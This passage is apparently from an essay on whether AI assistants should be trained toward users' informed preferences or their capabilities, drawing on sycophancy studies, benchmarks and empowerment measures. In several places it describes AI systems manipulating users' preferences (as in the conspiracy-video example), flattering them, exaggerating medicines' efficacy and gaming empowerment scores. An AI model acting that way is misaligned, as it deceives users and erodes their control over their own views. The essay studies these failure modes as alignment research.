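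This should worry anyone who treats a thumbs up as a sign that a conversation was good for the user. The ratings don't count against idealized preferences, though, because users who believed something false lacked information, and users who regretted a message had already changed their minds about it. (The low ratings in cases of regret are partly a product of the method, because regret was one of the signs the researchers used to find those cases.) A preference model (also called a reward model) neither favoured nor discouraged such replies much, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a different reply.

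Sharma and colleagues judge each conversation by the user's own deeper values, so they could not easily have found evidence against idealized preferences. Under their definition, neither deferring to an assistant nor losing a skill is disempowering in itself. For example, someone who forgets how to navigate by the stars but has GPS isn't disempowered under this definition. Victor isn't either if his values favour letting the assistant decide, although a capability theorist might say he is.

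A study that showed people their own behaviour is a better guide to what they want on reflection. In *LLMs as Oracles*, Cheng, Lam and colleagues (2026) analysed about 140,000 messages that 52 people had sent to ChatGPT or Claude. They then showed each person how often they had asked the assistant to tell them what to think or do, and how often they had asked for help working it out. Only 12 had correctly named their most common kind of request.

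Afterwards, 23 said they used AI more than they would like, 25 about the right amount and 4 too little. When asked to name one change, 19 said they would ask for fewer verdicts. This is evidence against relying on their actual habits, since a little information was enough to make them want something else. But six people leaned towards being told what to do, and Victor could be one of them. The sample is small, and Cheng and colleagues didn't check whether anyone changed their behaviour.

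People who hand over a task may still want the final say. In *Assistant or Actor?* (2026), 20 students tried an AI agent that could send emails and write files. Some regretted letting it act, even though it had done the job well, because they had expected it to ask before the last step. The students' average rating for the statement that they preferred to approve important actions was 4.6 on a five-point scale. Their requests therefore didn't fully express even their actual preferences.

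The benchmark by Sturgeon and colleagues is stricter. In one set of tests, the simulated user asks the assistant to make an important life decision, promises to act on the answer and gives a reason for not deciding alone, such as stress. Assistants score well if they hand the decision back. The average score was 39 per cent, with Anthropic's models at 60 per cent and xAI's at 18 per cent. A low score means that an assistant tends to do what the user asked. It can't show that the user would object on reflection, so it is a failure only if you already think that people should make such decisions themselves.

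A capability theorist could accept Victor leaving his decisions to the assistant, because Nussbaum lets people decline to use a capability, as a monk does when he fasts. But a monk who fasts can still eat the next day, whereas people who stop making decisions may get worse at making them. After ten years, Victor might no longer be able to tell whether the assistant was managing his money well. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) describes this danger, in which an AI delegate pursues a person's stated goal while gradually narrowing their capacity to revise it.

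For the same reason as with Ruth, a preference theorist will also want Victor to stay able to change his mind. Once a year, the assistant might show him its biggest decisions and the alternatives. A capability theorist would also encourage him to make some of the decisions himself, to keep in practice, even if he found it a nuisance and the assistant would have done better. The idealized and capability standards clearly recommend different things here, even though Victor has made no obvious mistake. Sugden would only ask that Victor be able to cancel the arrangement.

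### Help with coping

Rosa asks for what Baber calls life-adjustment. The assistant should help her with that under every standard in the table, but the standards differ on whether it should also mention an evening class.

An assistant that learned only from her ratings might never mention one. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people had short conversations with three assistants, one that agreed with them, one that challenged them and one that did neither. 54.6 per cent chose the agreeable one as the assistant they would most like to keep talking to. Those who chose it tended to say it understood them best, but they were no more likely than the others to say it gave the most useful advice.

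These people had tried the alternatives, so their choice was better informed than most. But they couldn't learn from a short conversation how months with an agreeable assistant would affect them, and the same paper reports that such assistants make dealing with other people feel harder and less satisfying over time. Someone who knew that might choose differently. The result is a reason not to treat a preference based on a quick trial as informed, but it doesn't count against relying on properly informed preferences.

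Rosa also has a good reason to want the assistant to stick to what she asked for. According to *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026), people who rated an AI's support above a human's were mostly those who had chosen the AI. The AI's replies were equally empathetic whether or not people had got the partner they wanted, so the choice seems to have changed how they experienced the conversation. An assistant that turned every chat about a dull week into career advice could spoil the help Rosa came for.

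The same paper reports that AI support shifted people's preferences even when they hadn't chosen it. If Rosa says next year that coping is all she wants, the assistant's help may be part of the reason, so the assistant can't treat her contentment as independent evidence that it was right to say nothing. Her informed preferences may still be the right standard, but this makes them harder to discover.

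Suppose Rosa has never heard of a free class that would qualify her for a better job. A preference theorist can recommend telling her, since an informed Rosa might want to go. If she understands what the class could lead to and still isn't interested, the preference theorist has no further reason to bring it up, but a capability theorist does. On the capability view, the assistant might tell her when a new course opens, or keep her school certificates where she can find them, so that she could still apply at fifty-five. Sugden would also count each new opening as a gain for Rosa, although his criterion doesn't determine how often an assistant should tell her about them.

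The standards can't differ much here in what they require of an assistant, because it can find the application form but can't make the laundry promote anyone. Most of what a capability theorist wants for Rosa has to come from employers and governments.

### Carmen's pension

An informed Carmen would know how much tax she would pay on the pension and what she would have to live on at seventy. If she still wanted to cash it in for her brother, a theorist who counts all her preferences would have the assistant help her do it, while one who counts only her preferences about her own life would have it argue for keeping the pension. But it would be strange for an assistant to ignore her brother when she had asked for help with his therapy.

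Sen's standard doesn't give a single answer either. Cashing in the pension would help Carmen achieve a goal she thinks important but reduce her freedom to live well later. Nussbaum would add that nobody should have to choose between a brother's speech and a decent old age. Her objection is mainly to what the state provides, and it doesn't imply that the assistant should refuse to help Carmen.

Under both the idealized and capability standards, the assistant should first look for another way to cover the therapy, such as a public clinic or a grant for carers, because Carmen would presumably rather have both the therapy and the pension. The standards differ only if the assistant finds nothing. A preference theorist who counts all her preferences would then have it fill in the forms, while a capability theorist would have it at least try to persuade her to keep enough to live on.

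Assistants may put pressure on people like Carmen without any such theory. In another set of tests by Sturgeon and colleagues, a simulated user with a peculiar value, such as a love of palindromes, faces a decision in which that value conflicts with something more conventional, such as money. Assistants lose points if they steer the user towards the conventional benefit. The average score was 42 per cent. Anthropic's models scored lowest, at 25 per cent, although they were the best at handing important decisions back to users. An assistant can evidently leave a decision to the user and still push them towards one option.

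This result shows that an assistant can depart from what people want without having found anything wrong with what they want. It isn't evidence against actual or idealized preferences, because the user's love of palindromes needn't rest on any mistake. Carmen might meet less resistance, since caring for a brother is a much more familiar aim. The marks are also open to disagreement. When 468 people judged a sample of replies from across the benchmark, they agreed with one another less than the marking model agreed with their average.

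If the assistant refused to fill in the forms, Carmen could fairly call it paternalistic. In *Positive Alignment*, Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026) distinguish guidance users have authorized from goals others impose on them, and they accept that some people will want an assistant that simply follows instructions. Carmen could ask in advance for a warning whenever she was about to give up too much for her brother. The assistant would then argue with her about the pension because she had asked it to, and she could still tell it to fill in the forms.

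## Idealized preferences and capabilities as targets for AI training

Carmen can tell her assistant in advance when to argue with her, but the company that trains it has to decide how the assistant should treat millions of people before any of them have used it. The company also has to express that decision in a form that training can use, such as a score for each reply, examples to imitate or written principles. Neither idealized preferences nor capabilities come in such a form. Nobody can observe what a well-informed Carmen would want, and a conversation about pension forms shows very little of her capability set.

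### Extrapolated volition and second thoughts

In the most ambitious version of the idealized target, *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky (2004) proposed that a very powerful AI should do what humanity would want if people knew more, could think faster and had become more like the people they wish to be, wherever their wishes would then agree. This is roughly Railton's ideal adviser for a whole species, but these idealized people do not exist, so a developer who wants to train a model on the target cannot ask them what they want. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, class it with targets that treat one way of evaluating outcomes as correct. They do not object to such a target if it leads to good behaviour, but someone first has to decide which evaluation is correct.

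Developers can get closer to informed preferences by changing how they ask for ratings. Suppose a man believes that a herbal tea cures infections and likes replies that agree with him. A developer could ask which reply he would prefer if his belief turned out to be false. In *Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws*, Kazeev and Phan (2026) link this method to Zhi-Xuan and colleagues and call it an improvement on ordinary feedback, but only a partial one, because the man's beliefs can still influence his answer.

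Developers can also ask people for their ratings later. Emre would probably rate finished homework more highly on the evening he gets it than on the day after his exam. *Constructive Alignment* proposes that the developer measure, at some later time T, how far the person wishes things had gone differently, and allow the assistant to follow only policies that keep this regret below a set limit. But the developer has to choose T, and Emre may judge differently at seventeen and at thirty. A company that waits years for each rating also learns very slowly, and the assistant has those years to influence the person who gives it.

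### Asking for values instead of ratings

A rating shows which reply someone liked but not why. In *Full-Stack Alignment*, Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) argue that a preference ordering looks the same whether it comes from a value, an addiction or social pressure. They add that a developer can't ask about every possible comparison, and needs some idea of what values are to choose which comparisons to ask about. For example, a developer might test whether someone values integrity by asking about cases where telling the truth would be unkind, but only someone who already understands integrity would think to ask about those cases.

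In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, Klingefjord and colleagues (2024) ask people directly about their values. Each participant helps to produce a "values card" that describes something they care about. The researchers then build a "moral graph", in which each entry names a situation and two cards, and participants consider the second card wiser than the first. In a situation about feeding a family, one card might describe always serving oneself last, and another might describe looking after everyone, oneself included. If people who know both cards think the second is wiser, a developer has a reason beyond its own list to train towards it.

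Participants overwhelmingly endorsed the cards and said they had a clearer idea of what was important to them. This is good evidence that the method captures what people think they value, but the deferential wife would also endorse a card that reflected her deference. The links between cards might do more to correct adapted wants, since they record what people regard as an improvement. But if Meena disagreed with the others about which card was wiser, the developer would have to choose between her judgment and theirs, and Sugden's worry about the town and its betting shop would apply again.

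A company can also write the standard down. Under Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* (2026), which the company uses in training, relying on Claude is acceptable if the person would endorse doing so on reflection. Claude can therefore write a program for someone who only needs the program, but should be more careful with someone who wants to learn to write their own. This is an informed preference standard that doesn't require a considered rating from every user. But Claude has to guess what a particular user would endorse, and it may instead guess what most people would endorse. The models that steered palindrome lovers towards money seem to have made this kind of mistake.

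Edelman and colleagues criticize written principles in general because plain text doesn't determine what a value is or how it applies to a new case. They give the example of AI moderators that ban members of minorities for reclaiming slurs. They would give values more structure so that an assistant could work out what a user cares about. For example, it could work out that a user who asks about health wants vitality and joy rather than the longest possible life. They admit this approach is still mostly theoretical.

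In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reject the idea that alignment means matching preferences. They propose that everyone with a stake in AI systems negotiate the standards those systems should follow. Kazeev and Phan object that people with bad values may write them into the agreement. For example, a majority that thinks moulding bricks is men's work might agree that an assistant shouldn't suggest the job to Jayamma.

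### Marking replies against a list

A capability theorist could start from Nussbaum's list of central capabilities. Ratti and Graves (2025), in *A Capability Approach to AI Ethics*, use it to audit medical AI tools. The auditor asks what benefit a tool promises and which central capability it concerns, then examines the conversion factors that determine whether people can get that benefit. They compare this with a law that keeps children in school until eighteen, which may do little for girls whose neighbours disapprove or who live too far away.

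Training, unlike an audit of a tool, requires judging each reply. A developer could turn the list into a marking scheme for another model, as Sturgeon and colleagues did with their six kinds of behaviour. That model might check whether a reply leaves Emre able to do the next problem alone, or tells a patient that there is a second treatment. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* doesn't let gains in one area make up for falling below a critical threshold in another, and the marks could be combined in the same way. If the threshold is 3, a reply that gets 9 for health and 1 for control over one's life fails, although its average is 5.

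The marker usually sees only the conversation, so it has little information about conversion factors. For example, instructions for applying for a loan give a new option only to someone with a bank account and identity papers. Not every added option deserves marks, either. Ratti and Graves point out that the capability to become a hitman conflicts with human flourishing. The people who write a marking scheme therefore have to take and defend a view about which capabilities matter.

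### Empowerment in bits

Researchers in reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trial and error from a numerical reward, have a measure of opportunity that needs no list. They call it *empowerment*. If A is a person's action and S′ is the state of the world that follows, the person's empowerment is

max over p(a) of I(A;S′).

Here p(a) is the probability of each action, and I(A;S′) is the mutual information between action and result, or how much an observer learns about the result by knowing the action. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) splits it into two parts:

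I(A;S′) = H(S′) − H(S′|A).

H measures uncertainty in bits. Four equally likely results give 2 bits, and eight give 3. The first term is high when a person can bring about many different states, and the second is low when each action has a predictable result.

Suppose Elena is in the lobby of a building whose lift has buttons for floors 1 to 4.

| Lift | Uncertainty about where she ends up | Uncertainty once we know the button | Empowerment |
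|---|---|---|---|
| Works | 2 bits | 0 bits | 2 bits |
| Goes to a random floor whichever button she presses | 2 bits | 2 bits | 0 bits |
| Stays in the lobby if she presses 3 or 4 | 1.58 bits | 0 bits | 1.58 bits |

In the last row, Elena can end up in three places. If she pressed all four buttons equally often, she would stay in the lobby half the time, and the mutual information would be 1.5 bits. Empowerment is the largest mutual information that any mixture of actions can produce. Here, that mixture puts her in each place a third of the time, which gives log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits.

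Empowerment is recognizably a measure of capability. If the lift breaks down completely, Elena's empowerment falls to zero, while a neighbour who can climb the stairs loses nothing. Calculating it doesn't require knowing where Elena wants to go, and the figure stays the same if she stops wanting to go anywhere.

### Assistants that learn to empower people

In *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024) trained assistants on a variant of empowerment called *effective empowerment*. It uses the actions a person actually tends to take instead of the best possible mixture of actions, because a system can only observe actual behaviour. The system learns to predict future states with and without the person's latest action as input. The more the action improves the prediction, the more reward the assistant gets.

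In one test, a simulated person had to reach a goal on a grid while the assistant moved blocks. With two blocks, the new method did about as well as an earlier empowerment method. With more blocks it did much better, while the earlier method did worse than an assistant that moved at random. The researchers also used Overcooked, a cooking game in which two players share a kitchen. The assistant's partner was a program that had learned to imitate human players. These were the average scores in three kitchens:

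| Kitchen | Effective empowerment | Inferring the person's goal | Earlier empowerment method | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric Advantages | 72.0 | 60.3 | 36.7 | 59.4 |
| Coordination Ring | 8.4 | 6.0 | 5.7 | 6.0 |
| Cramped Room | 91.3 | 39.2 | 5.1 | 69.3 |

An assistant can evidently help someone cook without a model of what they want. The experiment is weaker evidence against learning preferences, because the method that tried to infer the partner's goal barely beat random moves in one kitchen and did far worse in another, and a better version of it might have done well.

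Myers and colleagues also proved that, over a long enough period, more effective empowerment guarantees people at least a certain average reward. But the proof assumes that people's goals are spread evenly over all possible states, so that a person is as likely to want to stand in a particular corner of the kitchen as to serve the soup.

Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, applied the idea to a language model that suggests code while someone types. They reasoned that when a programmer's next words are easy to predict, writing them gives the programmer little influence over the finished program. The assistant should write those parts and stop where a real decision begins. For each training example, they took a partly written program and found the longest continuation that satisfied

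−log₂ P(continuation | program so far) < η,

where the assistant model itself, before this training, estimated the probability P. With η = 4, the continuation has to have a probability above 1 in 16. They then trained the assistant to suggest exactly that much. This needed no ratings at all, only finished programs, which in this case a different language model had written.

In simulations with one small model as the assistant, a simulated programmer solved more than twice as many problems with the new method as with the best alternative. Eighteen people then tried an empowering assistant trained this way and an untrained one that could suggest up to 20 tokens (short pieces of text) at a time. They used each for fifteen minutes without knowing which was which. Fourteen said they would enjoy using the empowering assistant more. Participants accepted 8.08 per cent of its suggestions, compared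 with 6.18 per cent of the other's, and later deleted less of what they had accepted from it. The empowering assistant made about 208 suggestions per person, compared with 333 from the other, and its suggestions were about half as long.

The study with real people evaluated a capability target by how much they preferred the result, and people seem to like an assistant that stops at the right point. The study didn't test whether they could program better afterwards, and much of the benefit may come from shorter and more cautious suggestions. The method also estimates only an upper limit on how much influence the next word can have, and doesn't measure what a programmer can build.

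Ellis and colleagues suggest that future agents could notice when a person would predictably do something and do it for them. This would be convenient for filling in an address, but adapted choices are predictable too. If Jayamma had turned down every training course for twenty years, such an agent might turn down the next one without asking her.

### What the bits leave out

When every action's result is certain, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of different results, so it has the same problems as ranking menus by their length. Elena has 2 bits of empowerment whether her options are four empty storerooms or a clinic, a library, a café and her office.

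*Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) shows how badly maximizing empowerment can mislead an assistant. In its example, a person has four possible goals and three steps in which to act. One assistant blocks all four goals but gives the person seven switches. At each step the person can flip one switch or do nothing, which makes 8 choices per step, 8³ = 512 possible histories, and 9 bits of empowerment. Another assistant disables the switches and makes every goal reachable. The person can then reach one of the four goals at one of the three steps, or none, which makes 13 histories and about 3.7 bits. An assistant that maximized empowerment would choose the switches, although they don't help with any of the person's goals.

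A further problem with effective empowerment is that it depends on what people actually do. Suppose Elena only ever goes to floors 1 and 2, equally often. Her effective empowerment is 1 bit whether or not the lift also reaches floors 3 and 4. If she always goes to floor 1, it is zero. Similarly, if a woman has stopped trying for better jobs, her effective empowerment would not fall when an employer closed those jobs to her. The original measure counts those jobs whether or not she tries for them, but researchers adopted effective empowerment because it is easier to estimate.

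A remedy is to measure goals. Heitzig and Potham, whose work Ruiz-Serra and colleagues build on, ask how likely a person would be to reach each goal g if they pursued it. Call this probability C(g), leaving out a discount for delay. The person's power is then

log₂ of the sum over g of C(g)^ζ, with ζ greater than 1.

The exponent gives extra weight to goals that are more likely to be achieved. With ζ = 2, one certain goal contributes 1 to the sum, while two goals that each have a 50 per cent chance together contribute 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5. The switchboard contributes nothing, because it leads to none of the four goals. But someone has to choose which goals go on the list, and Ruiz-Serra and colleagues warn that a system trained on this measure can game the choice of its own goals. Sen would leave the list to public reasoning and Nussbaum would supply one, so anyone using the measure still faces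 their disagreement.

An assistant that empowers its user can also disempower other people who share the same space and resources. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) put a user, a bystander and an assistant on simulated grids with walls and boxes. They trained the assistant to increase the user's effective empowerment, then compared the bystander's empowerment with its level under a reference assistant, such as one that acted at random. Depending on the conditions, the bystander ended up with less empowerment in 27 to 96 per cent of the grids. These are very simple worlds, but a manager's assistant that reserves every good meeting room would have the same effect on colleagues. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* proposes combining everyone's power fairly across people and over time. A developer would have to add this aim to an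 assistant that serves one customer.

Some people also want fewer options. Myers and colleagues give the example of a couple who have a child and can then travel to fewer places on holiday. An assistant that maximized the couple's empowerment might try to discourage them from having the child. A preference theorist can count the choice as good for the couple because they prefer to have the child, and Nussbaum would say that they are exercising a capability. The example is a problem only for measures that treat every lost option as a loss.

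### When the assistant shapes what it learns

An assistant that learns from people's preferences can also change them. Carroll and colleagues study this with a model in which how a person evaluates outcomes is part of the world that the AI system acts on. In one example, Bob doesn't want to see conspiracy videos, but if the system shows him some, he becomes a conspiracy theorist and wants more. The first video scores −100 by Bob's original standards, and each later one scores +100 by his new ones. After three videos the total is +100, so a system that maximizes the sum of his reactions over time will turn him into a conspiracy theorist.

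Changing whose standards count doesn't reliably solve the problem. Carroll and colleagues compare eight targets, including these:

- *The person's first preferences.* Bob is safe if he starts out sceptical, but if he starts as a conspiracy theorist, the system will try to keep him one.
- *The person's last preferences.* The system has every reason to convert him, because only the converted Bob will judge it. Ordinary training on human feedback resembles this target, since people rate replies after reading them.
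- *The preferences the person would have had without the system.* The system doesn't help people improve on what they would have come to want anyway.
- *What every version of the person would accept.* The system may act only if each set of preferences the person could come to have rates the result at least as highly as doing nothing. In Bob's case, only doing nothing passes.

A privileged set of ideal preferences doesn't avoid this problem either. In an example adapted from Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate being one. A system that served this ambition would push him into poetry and keep him there, however miserable he became.

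Judging an assistant only by hindsight is risky, because a user who looks back fondly on ten years with it may have good reason to, or may have learned to like what it does. *Constructive Alignment* therefore combines hindsight with a limit on influence. The developer estimates what a person would have come to want under a baseline, such as minimal intervention or, for a pupil, a human tutor. The assistant may shift what the person wants only a limited distance from that baseline, both in any one step and in total. It also must not add to the factual errors that shape what people want.

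The paper acknowledges that a baseline of no intervention works badly when someone's preferences already reflect discrimination or addiction. For Jayamma, that baseline is a life in which nobody mentions the moulding job. A strict limit on influence would protect her from manipulation, but it would also preserve the preferences she has adapted to her circumstances.

A capability target seems to avoid these problems if it uses the original version of empowerment, because a system can't increase what Elena is able to do by making her content with less. This is a real advantage over scoring her satisfaction. Effective empowerment lacks this advantage because it depends on her behaviour. If Elena always goes to floor 1, an assistant could raise her score from 0 to 2 bits by persuading her to ride to all four floors at random.

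Even with the original version, the assistant could leave all of Elena's options available and still persuade her never to use most of them, and she might never reconsider. *Constructive Alignment* therefore argues that a measure of empowerment should cover people's beliefs and preferences as well as the world outside them. An assistant would then score lower for leaving Elena less able to change her mind. Ines's father denied her this same ability, and there is no agreed way to measure it in bits.

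A target based on results can also encourage lies. Kazeev and Phan point out that patients who are overconfident in a treatment are more likely to keep taking it. An assistant rewarded only for its users' health could therefore learn to exaggerate how well their medicines work. Like flattery, this would deceive users, but it would improve their health rather than win their approval.

### How the targets compare

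| | Idealized preferences | Capabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Considered ratings or interviews | Tests of what people can do, or records of their actions and the results |
| Disagreement | People want different things | People dispute the list, and one person's options can limit another's |
| Gaming | Flatter people, hide facts or change what they want | Add useless options, choose easy goals or lie for people's own good |
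| Checking | Give people the facts and ask again | See what people can do without help |

For most of what assistants do, preferences are easier to collect than data on capabilities. Nadia can say in a second whether she likes a hotel, while a capability theorist has little to measure. This advantage shrinks as the ratings become more considered, because interviews and follow-ups take time. Ellis and colleagues avoided ratings, but code suits their method unusually well, since the finished program contains all the choices the programmer made. By contrast, an assistant that helps Carmen with her pension rarely finds out what became of it.

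Capabilities are easier to check when they are skills. A maths exam shows whether Emre can solve equations without help, and nobody has to guess what he would want under better conditions. An opportunity is harder to check because a test has to show what would happen if someone pursued it. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues suggest a partial check that uses a service's records to compare how often people achieve the goal they are pursuing with how often they would achieve it by chance. They offer this as a measurement, not a training signal, and it works only if someone has correctly labelled each person's goal.

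Neither target removes disagreement between people. With preferences, two people can at least want different hotels without either being wrong. But when people disagree about rules for everyone, such as how far to limit harmful speech, Edelman and colleagues point out that a preference ranking leaves out the reasons they could argue about. A capability list can state reasons, but whoever writes it decides which ones to include.

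### One as the aim, the other as a limit

A developer could use both informed preferences and capabilities to build an assistant, with informed preferences as the objective and capabilities as a limit. Kazeev and Phan borrow this kind of design from constrained optimization. Their system's objective is competence, and its limits are accuracy, honesty and lawfulness. It pursues the objective as well as it can without ever breaking a limit to do so, and it declines if it can't act within the limits.

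There is good reason to use preferences as the objective and capabilities as the limit. An objective has to rank every pair of replies, including two hotel recommendations that leave Nadia equally free, and preferences can do this. A limit only has to detect serious losses, so a rough measure may be enough. Empowerment can't distinguish a library from a storeroom, but that doesn't matter if the developer uses it only to detect when someone can no longer leave the lobby. Nussbaum's thresholds also suit a limit better than an objective, since she never meant her list to measure how well a whole life is going.

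Under the opposite arrangement, the assistant would expand people's capabilities unless they objected. This might suit a tutor, whose pupils come to gain abilities, but it would be tiresome in an assistant that books hotels. People who want to be left alone, such as Rosa on a dull evening, would also have to object.

*Constructive Alignment* gives capabilities a smaller role. Its objective is an estimate of the person's well-being, which includes objective goods and satisfied preferences, and the assistant gives more weight to keeping options open when it is less sure what the person wants. This is Arrow's reason for valuing options, and it helps with Jill, who hasn't decided between engineering and teaching. It would do little for Jayamma, because her consistent choices would make the assistant very sure of her preferences. It would then stop protecting her options just when her preferences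 had adapted to her circumstances. A limit meant to catch adaptation has to apply even when the assistant is confident about what the person wants.

It also has to let people give things up. Otherwise the assistant would refuse to help a couple plan for a child or help Carmen cash in her pension. One workable rule would distinguish what people decide from what the assistant does on its own initiative. Carmen could give up her pension once she understood what she would lose, but the assistant couldn't give it up for her because it predicted that she would. Victor could hand over his savings as long as he could still take them back. The rule could be stricter about the ability to reconsider, since someone who loses it can't correct any of their other choices.

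Under this rule, an assistant that had watched Jayamma ignore twenty notices about training courses could stop reading them out to her. It couldn't cancel them without asking her, and it would have to tell her if the kiln opened the moulding jobs to women.
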